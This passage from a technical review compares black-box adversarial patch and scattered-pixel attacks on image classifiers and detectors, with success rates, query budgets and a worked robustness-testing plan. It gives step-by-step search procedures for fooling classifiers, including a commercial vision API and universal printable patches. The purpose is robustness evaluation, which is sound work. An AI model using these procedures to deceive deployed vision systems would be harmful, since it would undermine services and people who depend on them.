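The search failed more than 40% of the time with five circles, which gave it 35 numbers to set, but nearly always succeeded, and used fewer queries, with 100 circles and 700 numbers. As more triangles or rectangles were added, the success rate eventually levelled off or fell. Comparisons between types of shape are less reliable because Williams and Li capped a circle's radius at about five pixels but let triangles and rectangles be any size. The circles' better results may come from their size.

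### What it costs to keep the pixels together

Sparse-RS, the framework behind Patch-RS, also has a version that changes scattered pixels. It starts with a fixed number of random pixels and sets each to one of the eight extreme colours. For each query, it swaps some of these pixels for others elsewhere in the image, gives the new ones random colours, and leaves the rest unchanged. It keeps the swap if the loss falls. In an untargeted attack with 150 pixels, it swaps about 22 at a time at first and two at the end.

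Croce and colleagues tested this version on the same two networks and with the same 10,000-query budget as Patch-RS. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean and median number of queries.

| Pixels changed | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 scattered | 97.6% / 737 / 88 | 94.6% / 1,176 / 150 |
| 150 scattered | 100% / 171 / 25 | 100% / 359 / 49 |
| 400 in a square | 87.8% / 2,160 / 429 | 79.5% / 2,808 / 438 |
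| 1,776 in a frame | 90.2% / 2,366 / 763 | 94.0% / 1,992 / 588 |

On VGG, changing 150 scattered pixels fooled the classifier on every image, using a mean of 171 queries. The square had more than twice as many pixels, needed nearly 13 times as many queries and still failed on one image in eight. Changing 50 scattered pixels, about 0.1% of the image, also worked better than the square on both networks. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, because the success rate with 50 pixels varied by less than one percentage point over ten random seeds.

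This must be partly because scattered pixels can go wherever the classifier is most sensitive, whereas a square also has to include less useful pixels nearby. Scattered pixels are also easier to search because the algorithm can replace one bad pixel and leave the rest alone, while moving a square moves all 400 pixels at once. These experiments don't show how much each reason contributes.

The scattered attack succeeds sooner even though it searches a far larger set of candidates, presumably because a larger share of that set fools the classifier. Using eight colours, there are about $10^{578}$ ways to choose and colour 150 scattered pixels, compared with about $10^{366}$ ways to place and colour a 20×20 square.

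Targeted attacks show the same pattern. With a budget of 100,000 queries, changing 150 scattered pixels produced the target class on 98.2% of images on VGG and 95.6% on the ResNet. Patch-RS changed 1,600 pixels in a 40×40 square with a budget of 50,000 queries, and reached 72.7% and 55.6%. The scattered attack had already reached about 90% and 80% after 20,000 queries, so its larger budget was not the main reason for the gap.

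A tester cannot use these figures to estimate robustness to patches, because a sticker on an object cannot change an arbitrary set of 150 pixels the way editing the image file can. A classifier may still resist most small squares even if changing 50 scattered pixels can fool it almost every time.

### A frame around the image

The frame attack changes only a thin border, so it never covers an object in the middle of the image. A two-pixel frame contains $224^2-220^2=1{,}776$ pixels (Croce and colleagues print 1,176, apparently a misprint). The frame's position is fixed, so the search changes only its colours.

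The first version of this attack recoloured whole squares, as Square Attack does, but squares inside the frame could be at most two pixels wide. Croce and colleagues then let the squares extend beyond the frame and recoloured only the part inside, which is usually a longer strip. They also started from random colours instead of stripes and ended the search by changing single colour channels. These changes raised the success rate from 77.8% to 90.2% on VGG and from 80.7% to 94.0% on the ResNet. Both versions could produce the same frames, so the gain came entirely from how the search moved among them.

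The remaining failures also came from the search. A white-box attack with the same frame fooled both networks on every image, so a working frame always existed.

The ResNet was harder to fool than VGG with a square but easier to fool with a frame. The gap was wider in targeted attacks with a three-pixel frame, which succeeded against the ResNet on 88.0% of images and against VGG on 65.7%. A tester who compares two classifiers using only one kind of change could therefore misjudge which is more robust.

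### How many queries a linear model would need

A result about a much simpler classifier helps explain why an attack can succeed without testing every pixel. In Proposition 4.1 of *Sparse-RS*, Croce and colleagues consider a linear model with $d$ features, each of which is 0 or 1. Flipping a feature shifts the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. An attacker who may flip $k$ features would do best to flip the $k$ most damaging, but finding them by measuring every weight takes about $d$ queries. The proposition gives the expected number of queries for an easier goal, finding any $k$ of the $m$ most damaging features.

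The search keeps a set of $k$ flipped features. For each query it swaps a random member of the set for a random feature outside it, and keeps the swap if the score improves. Suppose the set already contains $i$ features from the best $m$. A swap adds another if it removes one of the $k-i$ others and brings in one of the $m-i$ good features still outside. The probability is

$$\frac{k-i}{k}\cdot\frac{m-i}{d-k}.$$

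Such a swap always improves the score, so the search keeps it, and it never trades a good feature for one outside the best $m$. The expected wait for each new good feature is one divided by this probability. Adding up the waits, starting from a set with no good features, gives an expected total of

$$T=k(d-k)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{j\,(m-k+j)},$$

where $j=k-i$ counts the features in the set that the search still has to replace. As long as $m$ is larger than $k$, Croce and colleagues show that this total stays below

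$$B=\frac{k(d-k)(2+\ln k)}{m-k}.$$

An ImageNet image of 224×224 pixels has $d=150{,}528$ colour values. With $k=150$ and $m=15{,}000$, about the best tenth, the upper bound is

$$150{,}378\times150\times\frac{7.01}{14{,}850}\approx10{,}650.$$

The exact sum is about 8,480 queries, roughly one eighteenth of the number needed to measure every weight. On average, the first good feature takes ten queries and the last takes about 1,500. The last ten features take more than half the total because by then nearly every swap removes a feature that was already good.

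When $m$ is much larger than $k$, the bound is close to $k(\ln k+2)\,d/m$, so it depends on the share of features that are useful and hardly at all on the total number of features. If the search must find the best 150 features, it needs about 37 million queries, far more than it would need to measure every weight. The bound drops below $d$ only when $m$ exceeds about 1,200, or 0.8% of the features.

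Croce and colleagues say that the analysis does not transfer directly to neural networks. Many networks are linear within small regions, so the result holds approximately for small changes, but setting a pixel to black or bright red is a large change. In a network, the effect of one pixel can depend on the others, so a swap that helps now may weaken the attack after ten more swaps. The proposition also treats the three colour values of a pixel as separate features, while the pixel attack replaces all three together.

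A square patch breaks the assumptions more seriously because its pixels have to stay together. The search cannot swap one of them for a better pixel elsewhere in the image. Moving the square replaces many pixels at once and changes which colours are useful.

The worked example does not predict real query counts either. Fifty pixels have 150 colour values, the same $k$ as in the example, yet half of the 50-pixel attacks on VGG succeeded within 88 queries. The classifier makes a mistake long before the search has found 150 of the most damaging values.

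### Leaving colour out of the search

*BRUSLEATTACK* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024), a later scattered-pixel attack, fixes each pixel's possible new colour before the search begins. It generates one random image in which every colour value is 0 or 1. The attack then searches only over which pixels to copy from that image into the photograph, so each pixel has one possible new colour instead of eight.

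The attack also remembers what happened to each pixel. When removing a pixel from the set makes the loss rise, the pixel was probably important, and the attack becomes more likely to keep it in future. It scores each pixel by

$$s=\frac{a+z}{n+z}-1,$$

where $a$ counts how often its removal raised the loss, $n$ counts how often the pixel was in the set, and $z=0.01$ prevents division by zero. These scores update a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a list of probabilities. (The printed rule for $a$ counts pixels that the attack has just added, which contradicts the explanation beside it.) When choosing new pixels, the attack favours places where the random image differs most from the photograph, since larger changes should have more effect. As in Sparse-RS, it accepts a candidate only if the loss falls.

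Vo and colleagues also gave Sparse-RS the same kind of fixed random image, to test whether removing colour from the search was enough. The table shows the success of targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with about 500 changed pixels.

| Queries | Sparse-RS | Sparse-RS with fixed colours | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 69.3% | 67.3% | 88.6% |
| 6,000 | 82.1% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| 10,000 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

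Fixing the colours made Sparse-RS slightly worse. The search had fewer choices to make, but the share of candidates that succeeded apparently did not rise. BruSLeAttack's gain must therefore come from its memory, its preference for large changes, or its schedule for changing fewer pixels over time. Vo and colleagues credit the memory, but this test does not separate its effect from those of the other two.

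The lead at 4,000 queries may be overstated. Sparse-RS shrinks its steps on a schedule set by the total query budget, so a run planned for 4,000 queries would probably do better at that point than a longer run would. If the figures come from one long run, the last row is the fairest comparison.

Untargeted attacks leave less room for improvement. With 100 pixels and 5,000 queries against ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 98.6% of images and Sparse-RS on 95.4%. Against the transformer ViT-B/16, their success rates were almost equal, at 92.6% and 92.2%.

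Vo and colleagues also tried both attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service that returns only some of its scores. They minimized the gap between the top label's score and the target label's. With about 250 pixels changed and up to 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack produced the target label for all eight images shown, and Sparse-RS did so for four. Eight images are too few to estimate a success rate. In July 2026, *Random Logit Scaling*, a paper on defending classifiers, still treated BruSLeAttack as the strongest scattered-pixel attack that uses scores.

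### How STROKE draws its bars

STROKE, the attack by Gupta and colleagues, falls between scattered pixels and a single patch. It changes small connected areas but can spread them over the whole image. An untargeted run at 2% coverage has an add phase and a refine phase:

1. **Add:** try 25 strokes one at a time, each with a random position, angle and colour. Keep the one that leaves the true class with the lowest probability.
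2. Leave that stroke in place and add the next in the same way, until the strokes reach the coverage limit.
3. **Refine:** take out the first stroke and try 25 random replacements. Keep the best replacement if it lowers the true class's probability further, and otherwise put the old stroke back.
4. Do the same for the next stroke, going through the whole list repeatedly until the query budget runs out.

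The run stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the image. Each add step keeps one of its 25 candidate strokes, even if all of them raise the true class's probability, whereas the refine phase accepts only improvements. A bad early stroke therefore stays until its turn to be replaced in the refine phase.

Placing 21 strokes takes 525 queries, which leaves enough of a 10,000-query budget for about 379 rounds of replacement, or 18 per stroke. Difficult images can receive more than 21 strokes because the switch to refining depends on the average coverage across the batch.

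For targeted attacks, Gupta and colleagues shorten the strokes to six pixels. Covering 2% of the image then takes about 84 strokes and 504 numbers, and placing them all uses 2,100 queries. Shorter strokes can form a more detailed pattern, which a targeted attack is more likely to need.

The table gives the untargeted success rate and mean number of queries at a nominal coverage of 2%, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Gupta and colleagues also ran Patch-RS on four of the networks. ConvNeXt and DenseNet are convolutional networks, and Swin and DeiT are transformers.

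| Network | STROKE | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% / 796 | 92.4% / 1,557 |
| VGG-16 | 100.0% / 176 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 100.0% / 180 | 96.5% / 1,387 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 99.6% / 653 | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% / 1,131 | 94.3% / 2,915 |
| Swin-B | 98.4% / 780 | – |
| DeiT-B | 99.8% / 592 | 95.6% / 3,607 |

STROKE succeeded on at least 95% of images on every network, so its success does not depend on one type of architecture. On VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 it needed fewer than 200 queries on average, enough to place about seven strokes, so most attacks on those networks must have succeeded during the add phase.

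On ViT-B/16, STROKE leads Patch-RS by only 0.9 points, or about five images out of 500, but it used less than half as many queries. The *IMPACT* paper reported a 91.8% success rate and 1,524 queries for Patch-RS on this network. When Gupta and colleagues ran Patch-RS themselves, it succeeded more often but took nearly twice as many queries, and they do not explain the difference.

### Which strokes work best

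Gupta and colleagues varied the size, shape and colour of the strokes, again at 2% coverage and with 25 proposals per step. The bottom five shapes each have an area of about 36 pixels.

| Stroke | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 24×2 bar, white only | 95.2% / 1,125 | 91.4% / 1,490 |
| 24×2 bar, any colour | 98.4% / 796 | 95.2% / 1,131 |
| 18×2 bar | 99.4% / 799 | 96.8% / 1,067 |
| 6×6 square | 93.0% / 1,485 | 96.0% / 1,151 |
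| Circle, 6.8 pixels wide | 96.8% / 742 | 96.6% / 744 |
| Ellipse, 9.6×4.8 | 95.6% / 890 | 97.4% / 717 |
| Ellipse, 13.6×3.4 | 95.2% / 795 | 97.6% / 756 |

Allowing only white strokes halves the list from 126 numbers to 63, but lowers the success rate by three to four points and raises the mean number of queries by 32% to 41%. Colour is therefore worth searching here, unlike in BruSLeAttack. But the two attacks restrict colour differently, since BruSLeAttack can still use a random mixture of eight colours, while white strokes can only brighten the image.

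On ResNet-50, a circle 6.8 pixels wide succeeded more often than a 6×6 square of the same area and needed half as many queries. The two shapes are equally compact, so this result casts doubt on the conclusion Gupta and colleagues draw from the bars and squares, that long, thin strokes work best. Rounding the corners of such a small shape seems unlikely to matter that much, so something else may have differed between the two experiments. On ViT-B/16, circles and ellipses matched or nearly matched the best bar and used about 30% fewer queries. A tester could choose any of these shapes without losing much.

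The number of proposals per step matters about as much as the shape. On ViT-B/16, success rose from 91.6% with 10 proposals to 95.2% with 25 and 97.2% with 50. The mean number of queries was lowest with 25 proposals, at 1,131, compared with 1,239 with 10 and 1,235 with 50. The pattern was the same on ResNet-50. The attack accepts weaker strokes when it has few proposals to choose from, but a large number of proposals uses more queries per stroke than an easy image needs.

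### Whether the gain comes from spreading or searching

STROKE differs from Patch-RS in both what it can draw and how it searches. Gupta and colleagues tested the refinement part of the search by comparing the full attack with a version that only adds strokes. With 18×2 strokes on ResNet-50, refinement raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

The gain at 1% comes partly from using more queries. Fourteen such strokes cover 1% of the image, and placing them takes 350 queries. Even if difficult images receive several more strokes, the add-only version stops far short of the 10,000 queries available to the full attack. It could have used the remaining queries to restart with new random strokes. Without a comparison against such restarts, the 20.6-point gain measures the value of continuing to search, not of replacing strokes in particular.

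The choice of stroke also matters at 1% coverage. In STROKE's main test at this coverage, 24×1 strokes succeeded on 92.8% of images, eight percentage points more than the refined 18×2 strokes. The thinner strokes allow 21 separate marks instead of 14, which may be why they did better.

At 2%, the add-only result suggests that a simple search is enough when the attack can spread coloured marks all over the image. This version never moves or recolours a stroke after placing it, yet it reached 95.6%, compared with 92.4% for Patch-RS with a full budget. Some of that lead may come from extra coverage on difficult images, since Patch-RS cannot exceed its limit.

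The results were different for 6×6 squares spread over ResNet-50's input images and refined in the same way as the bars. They succeeded on 93.0% of images with 1,485 queries, almost the same as Patch-RS with its single square. Spreading the squares out may have helped, but limiting each to one colour may have offset the benefit, since Patch-RS can give every pixel its own colour. The comparison is hard to interpret because circles of equal area gave better results.

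The Sparse-RS experiments isolate the effect of spreading out the changed pixels better, though not perfectly. The scattered and square versions both start from random colours, accept only improvements and shrink their steps, yet the scattered version needed far fewer queries and changed fewer pixels. Spreading is therefore more likely than refinement to explain most of STROKE's advantage at 2% coverage, with refinement mattering more when the strokes cover less of the image. Two tests that Gupta and colleagues did not run would settle the question. One would run STROKE's search with every stroke confined to one movable square, and the other would let Patch-RS divide its square into separate pieces.

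## Choosing the patch size and the query budget

Patch size sets the attack being tested, since a classifier that resists small patches may still fail against larger ones. The query budget limits how thoroughly the tester can search for a patch of that size. Increasing either raises the success rate, so a success rate means little unless the tester also states both.

### Doubling the patch area

The table shows untargeted success rates and mean queries on ImageNet at two nominal coverages and two query budgets. Gupta and colleagues measured the STROKE figures and copied the rest from the *IMPACT* paper, so comparisons along a row are more reliable than comparisons between attacks.

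| Network and attack | 1%, 5,000 queries | 1%, 10,000 queries | 2%, 5,000 queries | 2%, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Patch-RS | 82.4% / 1,360 | 88.2% / 1,990 | 89.8% / 982 | 93.6% / 1,408 |
| ResNet-50, IMPACT | 87.2% / 1,236 | 90.0% / 1,518 | 94.2% / 676 | 96.4% / 1,044 |
| ResNet-50, STROKE | 90.0% / 1,045 | 92.8% / 1,469 | 96.8% / 700 | 98.4% / 796 |
| VGG-16, Patch-RS | 88.6% / 1,114 | 92.4% / 1,562 | 92.8% / 832 | 94.4% / 1,191 |
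| VGG-16, IMPACT | 92.8% / 862 | 94.6% / 1,310 | 94.2% / 841 | 95.2% / 1,069 |
| VGG-16, STROKE | 100% / 231 | 100% / 231 | 100% / 176 | 100% / 176 |
| ViT-B/16, Patch-RS | 80.2% / 1,457 | 86.2% / 2,175 | 87.4% / 1,052 | 91.8% / 1,524 |
| ViT-B/16, IMPACT | 85.6% / 1,315 | 88.4% / 1,652 | 92.8% / 880 | 95.0% / 1,157 |
| ViT-B/16, STROKE | 95.2% / 880 | 95.8% / 1,106 | 93.4% / 851 | 95.2% / 1,131 |

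On ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, doubling the patch coverage from 1% to 2% raises Patch-RS's success rate from 88.2% to 93.6% and cuts its mean query count from 1,990 to 1,408. Most of that reduction comes from fewer failures. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, failures contribute 1,180 queries to the mean at 1% coverage and 640 at 2%, which accounts for 540 of the 582 fewer queries. Successful runs are only slightly shorter, averaging about 820 queries instead of 920. IMPACT's success rate rises from 90.0% to 96.4%, and its mean query count falls from 1,518 to 1,044.

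Patch size mattered more when Gupta and colleagues ran Patch-RS themselves. Enlarging the patch from 1% to 2% raised the success rate by 7.6 points on DenseNet-121, 9.1 on ResNet-50, 12.2 on ViT-B/16 and 12.6 on DeiT-B. On DeiT-B, the mean number of queries per image fell by only 500, from 4,107 to 3,607, although the drop in failures should have saved about 1,260. Successful runs must have become longer on average, probably because many of the images on which only the larger patch succeeded needed many queries.

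STROKE gains nothing from the extra area on ViT-B/16. With 10,000 queries, its success rate goes from 95.8% to 95.2%, a difference of three images in 500, and its mean barely changes. One reason may be that doubling the coverage widens its strokes from one pixel to two without adding more strokes. But thicker strokes helped on ResNet-50, where the success rate rose from 92.8% to 98.4%.

Enlarging a single square patch with free colours can never make the classifier safer, because a 32×32 patch can contain any 22×22 patch and match the photograph's pixels everywhere else. If a test finds a lower success rate at the larger size, the cause is the search or chance. This argument does not apply to STROKE, because a thick stroke of one colour cannot reproduce a thin one.

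### Doubling the query budget

Raising the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries adds between zero and six percentage points to the untargeted success rates in the table. Patch-RS gains 5.8 points on ResNet-50 at 1% coverage but uses 630 more queries per image on average. Each additional success therefore takes about 10,900 queries, compared with about 1,650 per success under the smaller budget.

For Patch-RS, doubling the patch area raises the success rate slightly more than doubling the query budget on all three networks. On ResNet-50, a 2% patch with 5,000 queries succeeds on 89.8% of images, compared with 88.2% for a 1% patch with 10,000 queries. But a tester who enlarges the patch to save queries is measuring robustness to a different attack.

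The last few successes take many queries because some images are much harder to attack. This is clearest with STROKE because its steps do not depend on the budget, so a 5,000-query run is the same as the first half of a 10,000-query run. On ResNet-50 at 1% coverage, STROKE succeeds on 90% of images within 5,000 queries, using about 610 on average. The other 10% of images account for 63% of all the queries in the 10,000-query test, and STROKE succeeds on fewer than a third of those images.

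When a paper reports only the median and the mean, the gap between them shows the same tail. In Croce and colleagues' test of 20×20 patches on VGG, the median was 429 queries and the mean was 2,160. Half the images took at most 429 queries each, so they added at most 215 to the mean, and the harder half used at least 90% of the queries.

These calculations need care with attacks such as Patch-RS, whose schedule depends on the query budget, because the results for 5,000 and 10,000 queries should come from separate runs. The IMPACT figures for the two budgets cannot come from a single run. On ResNet-50 at 1% coverage, 10% of images are still unsolved after 10,000 queries. In a single run, those images alone should raise the mean query count by 500 between the two budgets, but it rises by only 282.

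### Why targeted attacks cost so much more

Croce and colleagues gave targeted attacks a 40×40 patch and 50,000 queries, four times the area and five times the query budget of their untargeted test. They chose a target class at random for each image. The table lists the success rate and the mean and median number of queries.

| Attack | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | 23.9% / 44,134 / 50,000 | 18.4% / 45,370 / 50,000 |
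| TPA | 5.1% / 29,934 / 34,000 | 6.0% / 31,690 / 34,667 |
| Sparse-RS with SignHunter | 63.6% / 25,634 / 19,026 | 48.6% / 31,250 / 50,000 |
| Sparse-RS with Square Attack | 70.9% / 23,749 / 15,569 | 53.7% / 32,290 / 40,122 |
| Patch-RS | 72.7% / 22,912 / 14,407 | 55.6% / 30,290 / 34,775 |
| White-box attack | 99.4% | 94.8% |

Despite the larger patch, the median query count for Patch-RS is about 34 times its untargeted value on VGG and 79 times on the ResNet. On the ResNet, the median is higher than the mean. Nearly half the attacks fail there, and the budget limits how much each failure can add to the mean. Successful attacks averaged about 12,700 queries on VGG and 14,600 on the ResNet.

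Targeted attacks also need fewer queries when they change scattered pixels. With 150 pixels and a budget of 100,000 queries, Croce and colleagues' attack used a mean of 9,895 queries and a median of 4,914 on VGG, and a mean of 14,470 and a median of 6,960 on the ResNet. It succeeded on more than 95% of images on both networks, so failures had much less influence on these means.

At 1–2% coverage, the results depend heavily on the attack and the network. The next table gives targeted success rates from the same comparison as the untargeted table above.

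| Network and attack | 1%, 5,000 queries | 1%, 10,000 queries | 2%, 5,000 queries | 2%, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Patch-RS | 7.6% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 20.0% |
| ResNet-50, IMPACT | 24.6% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50, STROKE | 20.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% | 43.0% |
| VGG-16, Patch-RS | 10.8% | 16.6% | 15.6% | 30.8% |
| VGG-16, IMPACT | 16.2% | 27.6% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| VGG-16, STROKE | 57.6% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 80.0% |
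| ViT-B/16, Patch-RS | 6.2% | 9.2% | 10.6% | 17.8% |
| ViT-B/16, IMPACT | 18.4% | 30.6% | 30.2% | 48.2% |
| ViT-B/16, STROKE | 43.2% | 69.6% | 51.6% | 70.8% |

With 10,000 queries, success ranges from 9.2% to 80.0%. Doubling the budget helps far more than it does in untargeted attacks, raising success by as much as 26 points for STROKE on ViT-B/16. Many of these searches were still finding patches when the budget ran out, so the success rate depends largely on when the tester stopped. One of IMPACT's two figures for VGG-16 at 2% coverage may be a misprint, because the extra queries add less than one point there but raise its success rate by at least half in each of its other five pairs of figures.

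On ViT-B/16, doubling the coverage of STROKE's targeted attack adds 8.4 points at 5,000 queries but only 1.2 points at 10,000, so the thicker strokes mostly made the attack faster.

Results on small images are a poor guide to the query budget ImageNet needs. Gupta and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, at 5% coverage with 5,000 queries. In targeted attacks, Patch-RS succeeded on 85.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 82.5% of CIFAR-100 images, while STROKE succeeded on 100% and 80.8%. STROKE's mean query count for targeted attacks rose from 186 on CIFAR-10 to 1,551 on CIFAR-100. Its mean for untargeted attacks fell slightly, from 56 to 46, perhaps because more classes give the classifier more ways to be wrong.

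### How much a good position is worth

In August 2025, Kimhi and colleagues published PatchMap, a benchmark in which they pasted ready-made patches at grid positions across ImageNet images. It covers ten patches, each at 50×50, 25×25 and 10×10 pixels, and records ResNet-50's prediction and confidence at every position.

The full design, with 50,000 images, would need about 19 billion classifier runs. Kimhi and colleagues report about 110 million, or 0.6% of that. Skipping positions where the patch would stick out of the frame removes less than 40% of the runs even for the largest patch. Unless the count is wrong, the results must come from a small sample of the images and patches.

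The table shows how often two of the patches fooled ResNet-50. "Best" counts an image as fooled if any position on the grid worked.

| Patch | Random | Fixed | Guided by segmentation | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50×50 | 39% | 32% | 46% | 84% |
| Plate, 25×25 | 19% | 15% | 21% | 79% |
| Electric Guitar, 50×50 | 32% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| Electric Guitar, 25×25 | 19% | 16% | 22% | 82% |

Position matters more for small patches. Cutting Plate's area to a quarter halves its success rate at random positions but lowers it by only five percentage points at the best position. Even at 10×10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, Plate succeeded in at least one position on 69% of images and Electric Guitar on 71%. The grid has more than 11,000 positions for a patch this small, so some of these successes may be on images that the classifier barely got right without the patch.

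The guided method uses a segmentation network, which estimates whether each pixel belongs to an object or the background. It places the patch where it covers the most object, without querying the classifier under attack. With the 50×50 Plate patch, this beat random placement by 6 to 7 points on four ordinarily trained networks, and the fixed positions by 8 to 17 points. On ResNet-50, it gained only 7 of the 45 points between random placement and the best position. For Electric Guitar, it gained 4 of 62. One reason may be that the segmentation network learned from a dataset with only 20 kinds of object, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

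Some of the gain may also come from hiding the object. Pasting a plain grey square in the same places would show how much.

PatchMap tests patches that are already finished, so it measures how much a good position helps, but not how many queries it takes to find one. Trying every position on the grid would take about 7,700 queries for a 50×50 patch, most of a typical budget, before the search had changed any colours. Random trials would take far fewer queries on images with many weak spots. If a patch works at 1% of positions, finding one of them takes 100 random trials on average. Segmentation uses no queries, so a tester could use it to choose the starting position for Patch-RS.

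### Letting the search choose the size

To find out how small a patch can be, a tester could let it grow during the search. PatchBandit, the attack on object detectors in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, enlarges its patch when progress stalls. An attack succeeds if it lowers the detector's confidence in its original top class by at least 0.25 and to 0.10 or less. The table shows the success rate and the median share of the image covered for the growing patch and two fixed sizes.

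| Detector | Growing patch | Fixed, 80×80 | Fixed, 160×160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% / 8.3% | 48.2% / 3.7% | 71.1% / 14.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% / 0.9% | 66.2% / 3.7% | 79.6% / 14.8% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% / 8.3% | 36.0% / 3.7% | 55.4% / 14.8% |

The growing patch succeeded more often than the large fixed patch, even though it could never exceed 160×160 pixels. It also used more queries, so some of its lead may come from searching for longer. Making it grow sooner hardly changed the success rates but raised the median coverage from 0.9% to 2.1% on Faster R-CNN and from 8.3% to 14.8% on YOLOS. Those searches moved to a larger size on images where a smaller patch could have worked.

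Someone testing a classifier could use the same method to find an upper limit on the size of the smallest patch that fools it on each image. The method cannot replace a test at a fixed size, because its success rate combines results from patches of many sizes.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a square sticker one seventh as wide as the image can make a ResNet-50 give any wrong answer. On a 224×224 image, the sticker is a 32×32 patch that covers 2.0% of the area. The tester has 500 images that the classifier gets right. At a success rate near 94%, the margin of error with 500 images is about two percentage points, compared with almost five with 100.

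The query budget depends on the purpose of the test. A test that imitates an outside attacker should use the number of queries the service would allow, which Williams and Li note may be far below 10,000. A test that measures robustness should use as many as the project can run. At the mean query counts reported for Patch-RS, a limit of 10,000 queries per image would result in 700,000 to 780,000 queries in total, which would take about ten hours at 20 queries per second. A limit of 5,000 would result in about 490,000 queries and lower the success rate by about four percentage points.

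The test could then run as follows.

1. Set the size and budget in advance, since Patch-RS plans its steps around the budget.
2. Try 50 images first. If more than half fail, consider a larger budget.
3. Run the search on all 500 images, stopping each run when the margin loss falls below zero or the budget runs out.
4. Restart the search on the failures with new random seeds. Stop after a round that fools fewer than five more images, which is 1% of the total.
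5. Report the success rate before and after the restarts, with the total number of queries for each.

Restarts use many queries because they run only on hard images. If 32 of the 500 images fail, four more attempts on each could take 1.28 million queries, more than the whole first pass.

Two runs of 5,000 queries may be better than one run of 10,000. With 1% coverage on ResNet-50, Patch-RS fails on 17.6% of images after 5,000 queries and 11.8% after 10,000. Two short runs would therefore do better if the second succeeded on more than a third of the images on which the first failed. The trial on 50 images is too small to settle this, but the tester can check it on the failures from a larger test.

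To test a smaller sticker as well, the tester can start with a 22×22 patch and try the 32×32 patch only on the images where the smaller one fails. Any image on which the small patch succeeds also counts as vulnerable to the large one. This saves queries, but finding the mean number of queries for the larger patch would still need a separate run on all the images.

A targeted test needs a different plan because, at the mean query counts Croce and colleagues report for 40×40 patches, 500 images would take between 11 and 15 million queries. Using 100 images would reduce that to between 2.3 and 3.0 million but widen the margin of error.

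### When the search finds no patch

When a search fails, a working patch may still exist for that image. In the targeted test on VGG, Patch-RS failed on 27.3% of images, while the white-box attack failed on only 0.6%, so almost all of the images on which Patch-RS failed had a working patch. On the ResNet, Patch-RS missed a working patch on at least 39% of all images.

Repeated failures are only limited evidence that no patch exists. If each run had a 45% chance of finding one, five runs would all fail about 5% of the time. If the chance were 26%, ten runs would all fail about as often. So even after ten failures, a patch may exist that this search rarely finds or that a different search would find easily.

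The measured success rate is a lower limit on how often a patch of that size can fool the classifier on the tested images. Comparing two classifiers at the same patch size and query budget can still mislead, because a working patch may be harder to find for one of them. In Croce and colleagues' targeted frame test, VGG looked much more robust than the ResNet under random search, but the white-box attack succeeded on every image against both.

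## Finding one patch that works on many images or in print

The searches described so far produce image-specific patches. Someone who puts a sticker on an object doesn't know which photographs it will appear in, or where in the frame, so they need a universal patch. Finding one from scores alone can take millions of queries.

### Summing the loss over many images

For a universal patch, the tester replaces the loss on one image with an average over images and positions. In the notation used earlier, a targeted attack looks for

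$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,M}\Big[L_{\text{CE}}\big(f((1-M)\odot x+M\odot\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is now a random image from outside the target class and $M$ marks a random position. Nobody can test every image at every position, so the search minimizes the sum of the losses over a small batch of images.

A universal patch has to work wherever it is placed, so the search no longer chooses a position and optimizes only the patch's colours. This gives up a possible gain, since Kimhi and colleagues found that the best position can more than double a ready-made patch's success rate.

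The choice of loss also matters more when a patch is optimized over several images. On a single image, a random search makes the same decisions whether it minimizes the cross-entropy or maximizes the target's probability, but the decisions can differ when these are summed over images. For example, a change might raise the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 on one image and lower it from 0.6 to 0.4 on another. The summed cross-entropy falls by 1.9, so the search accepts the change, even though the attack is still far from succeeding on the first image and may no longer succeed on the second. A search that summed probabilities would reject the change.

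### The universal version of Sparse-RS

Croce and colleagues adapted Sparse-RS to find targeted 50×50 patches, which cover 5% of the image. A run goes as follows.

1. Draw 30 training images and give each one a random position for the patch.
2. For 10,000 iterations, propose a change to the patch's colours, paste the new patch into all 30 images, and keep the change if the summed cross-entropy falls.
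3. Draw 30 new images and positions, and continue from the current patch.
4. Stop after 100,000 iterations, when the search has used ten batches.

The colour changes can come from Patch-RS, Square Attack or SignHunter. Whenever the batch changes, the program has to recalculate the current patch's loss, because the previous loss was summed over different images.

*Sparse-RS* gives its total query budget as 100,000 in the main text, but according to the appendix, each iteration makes 30 queries. One patch therefore takes about 3 million classifier evaluations, or about 42 hours at 20 queries per second. The rival attacks based on gradient estimation seem to have had the same limit, counted the same way, so the comparison between methods is still fair.

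Patch-RS needed a mean of 22,912 queries per image for image-specific targeted attacks with 40×40 patches on VGG, so 3 million queries would also be enough to attack about 131 images. A tester with fewer images to attack would save queries by treating each one separately. The universal patch needs no more queries once it exists, but each new target class needs another 3 million.

The published settings imply that the first 30 images influence the patch far more than the rest. The coloured squares start at 11 pixels wide. If their schedule is stretched to 100,000 iterations in the usual way, they shrink to three pixels by iteration 5,000, two by iteration 10,000 and one by iteration 20,000. Only the first batch of images would then shape the patch's broad pattern, and the other nine batches could adjust little more than small details. Changing the images more often at the start might help,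 but Croce and colleagues did not report testing this.

### Why the images have to change

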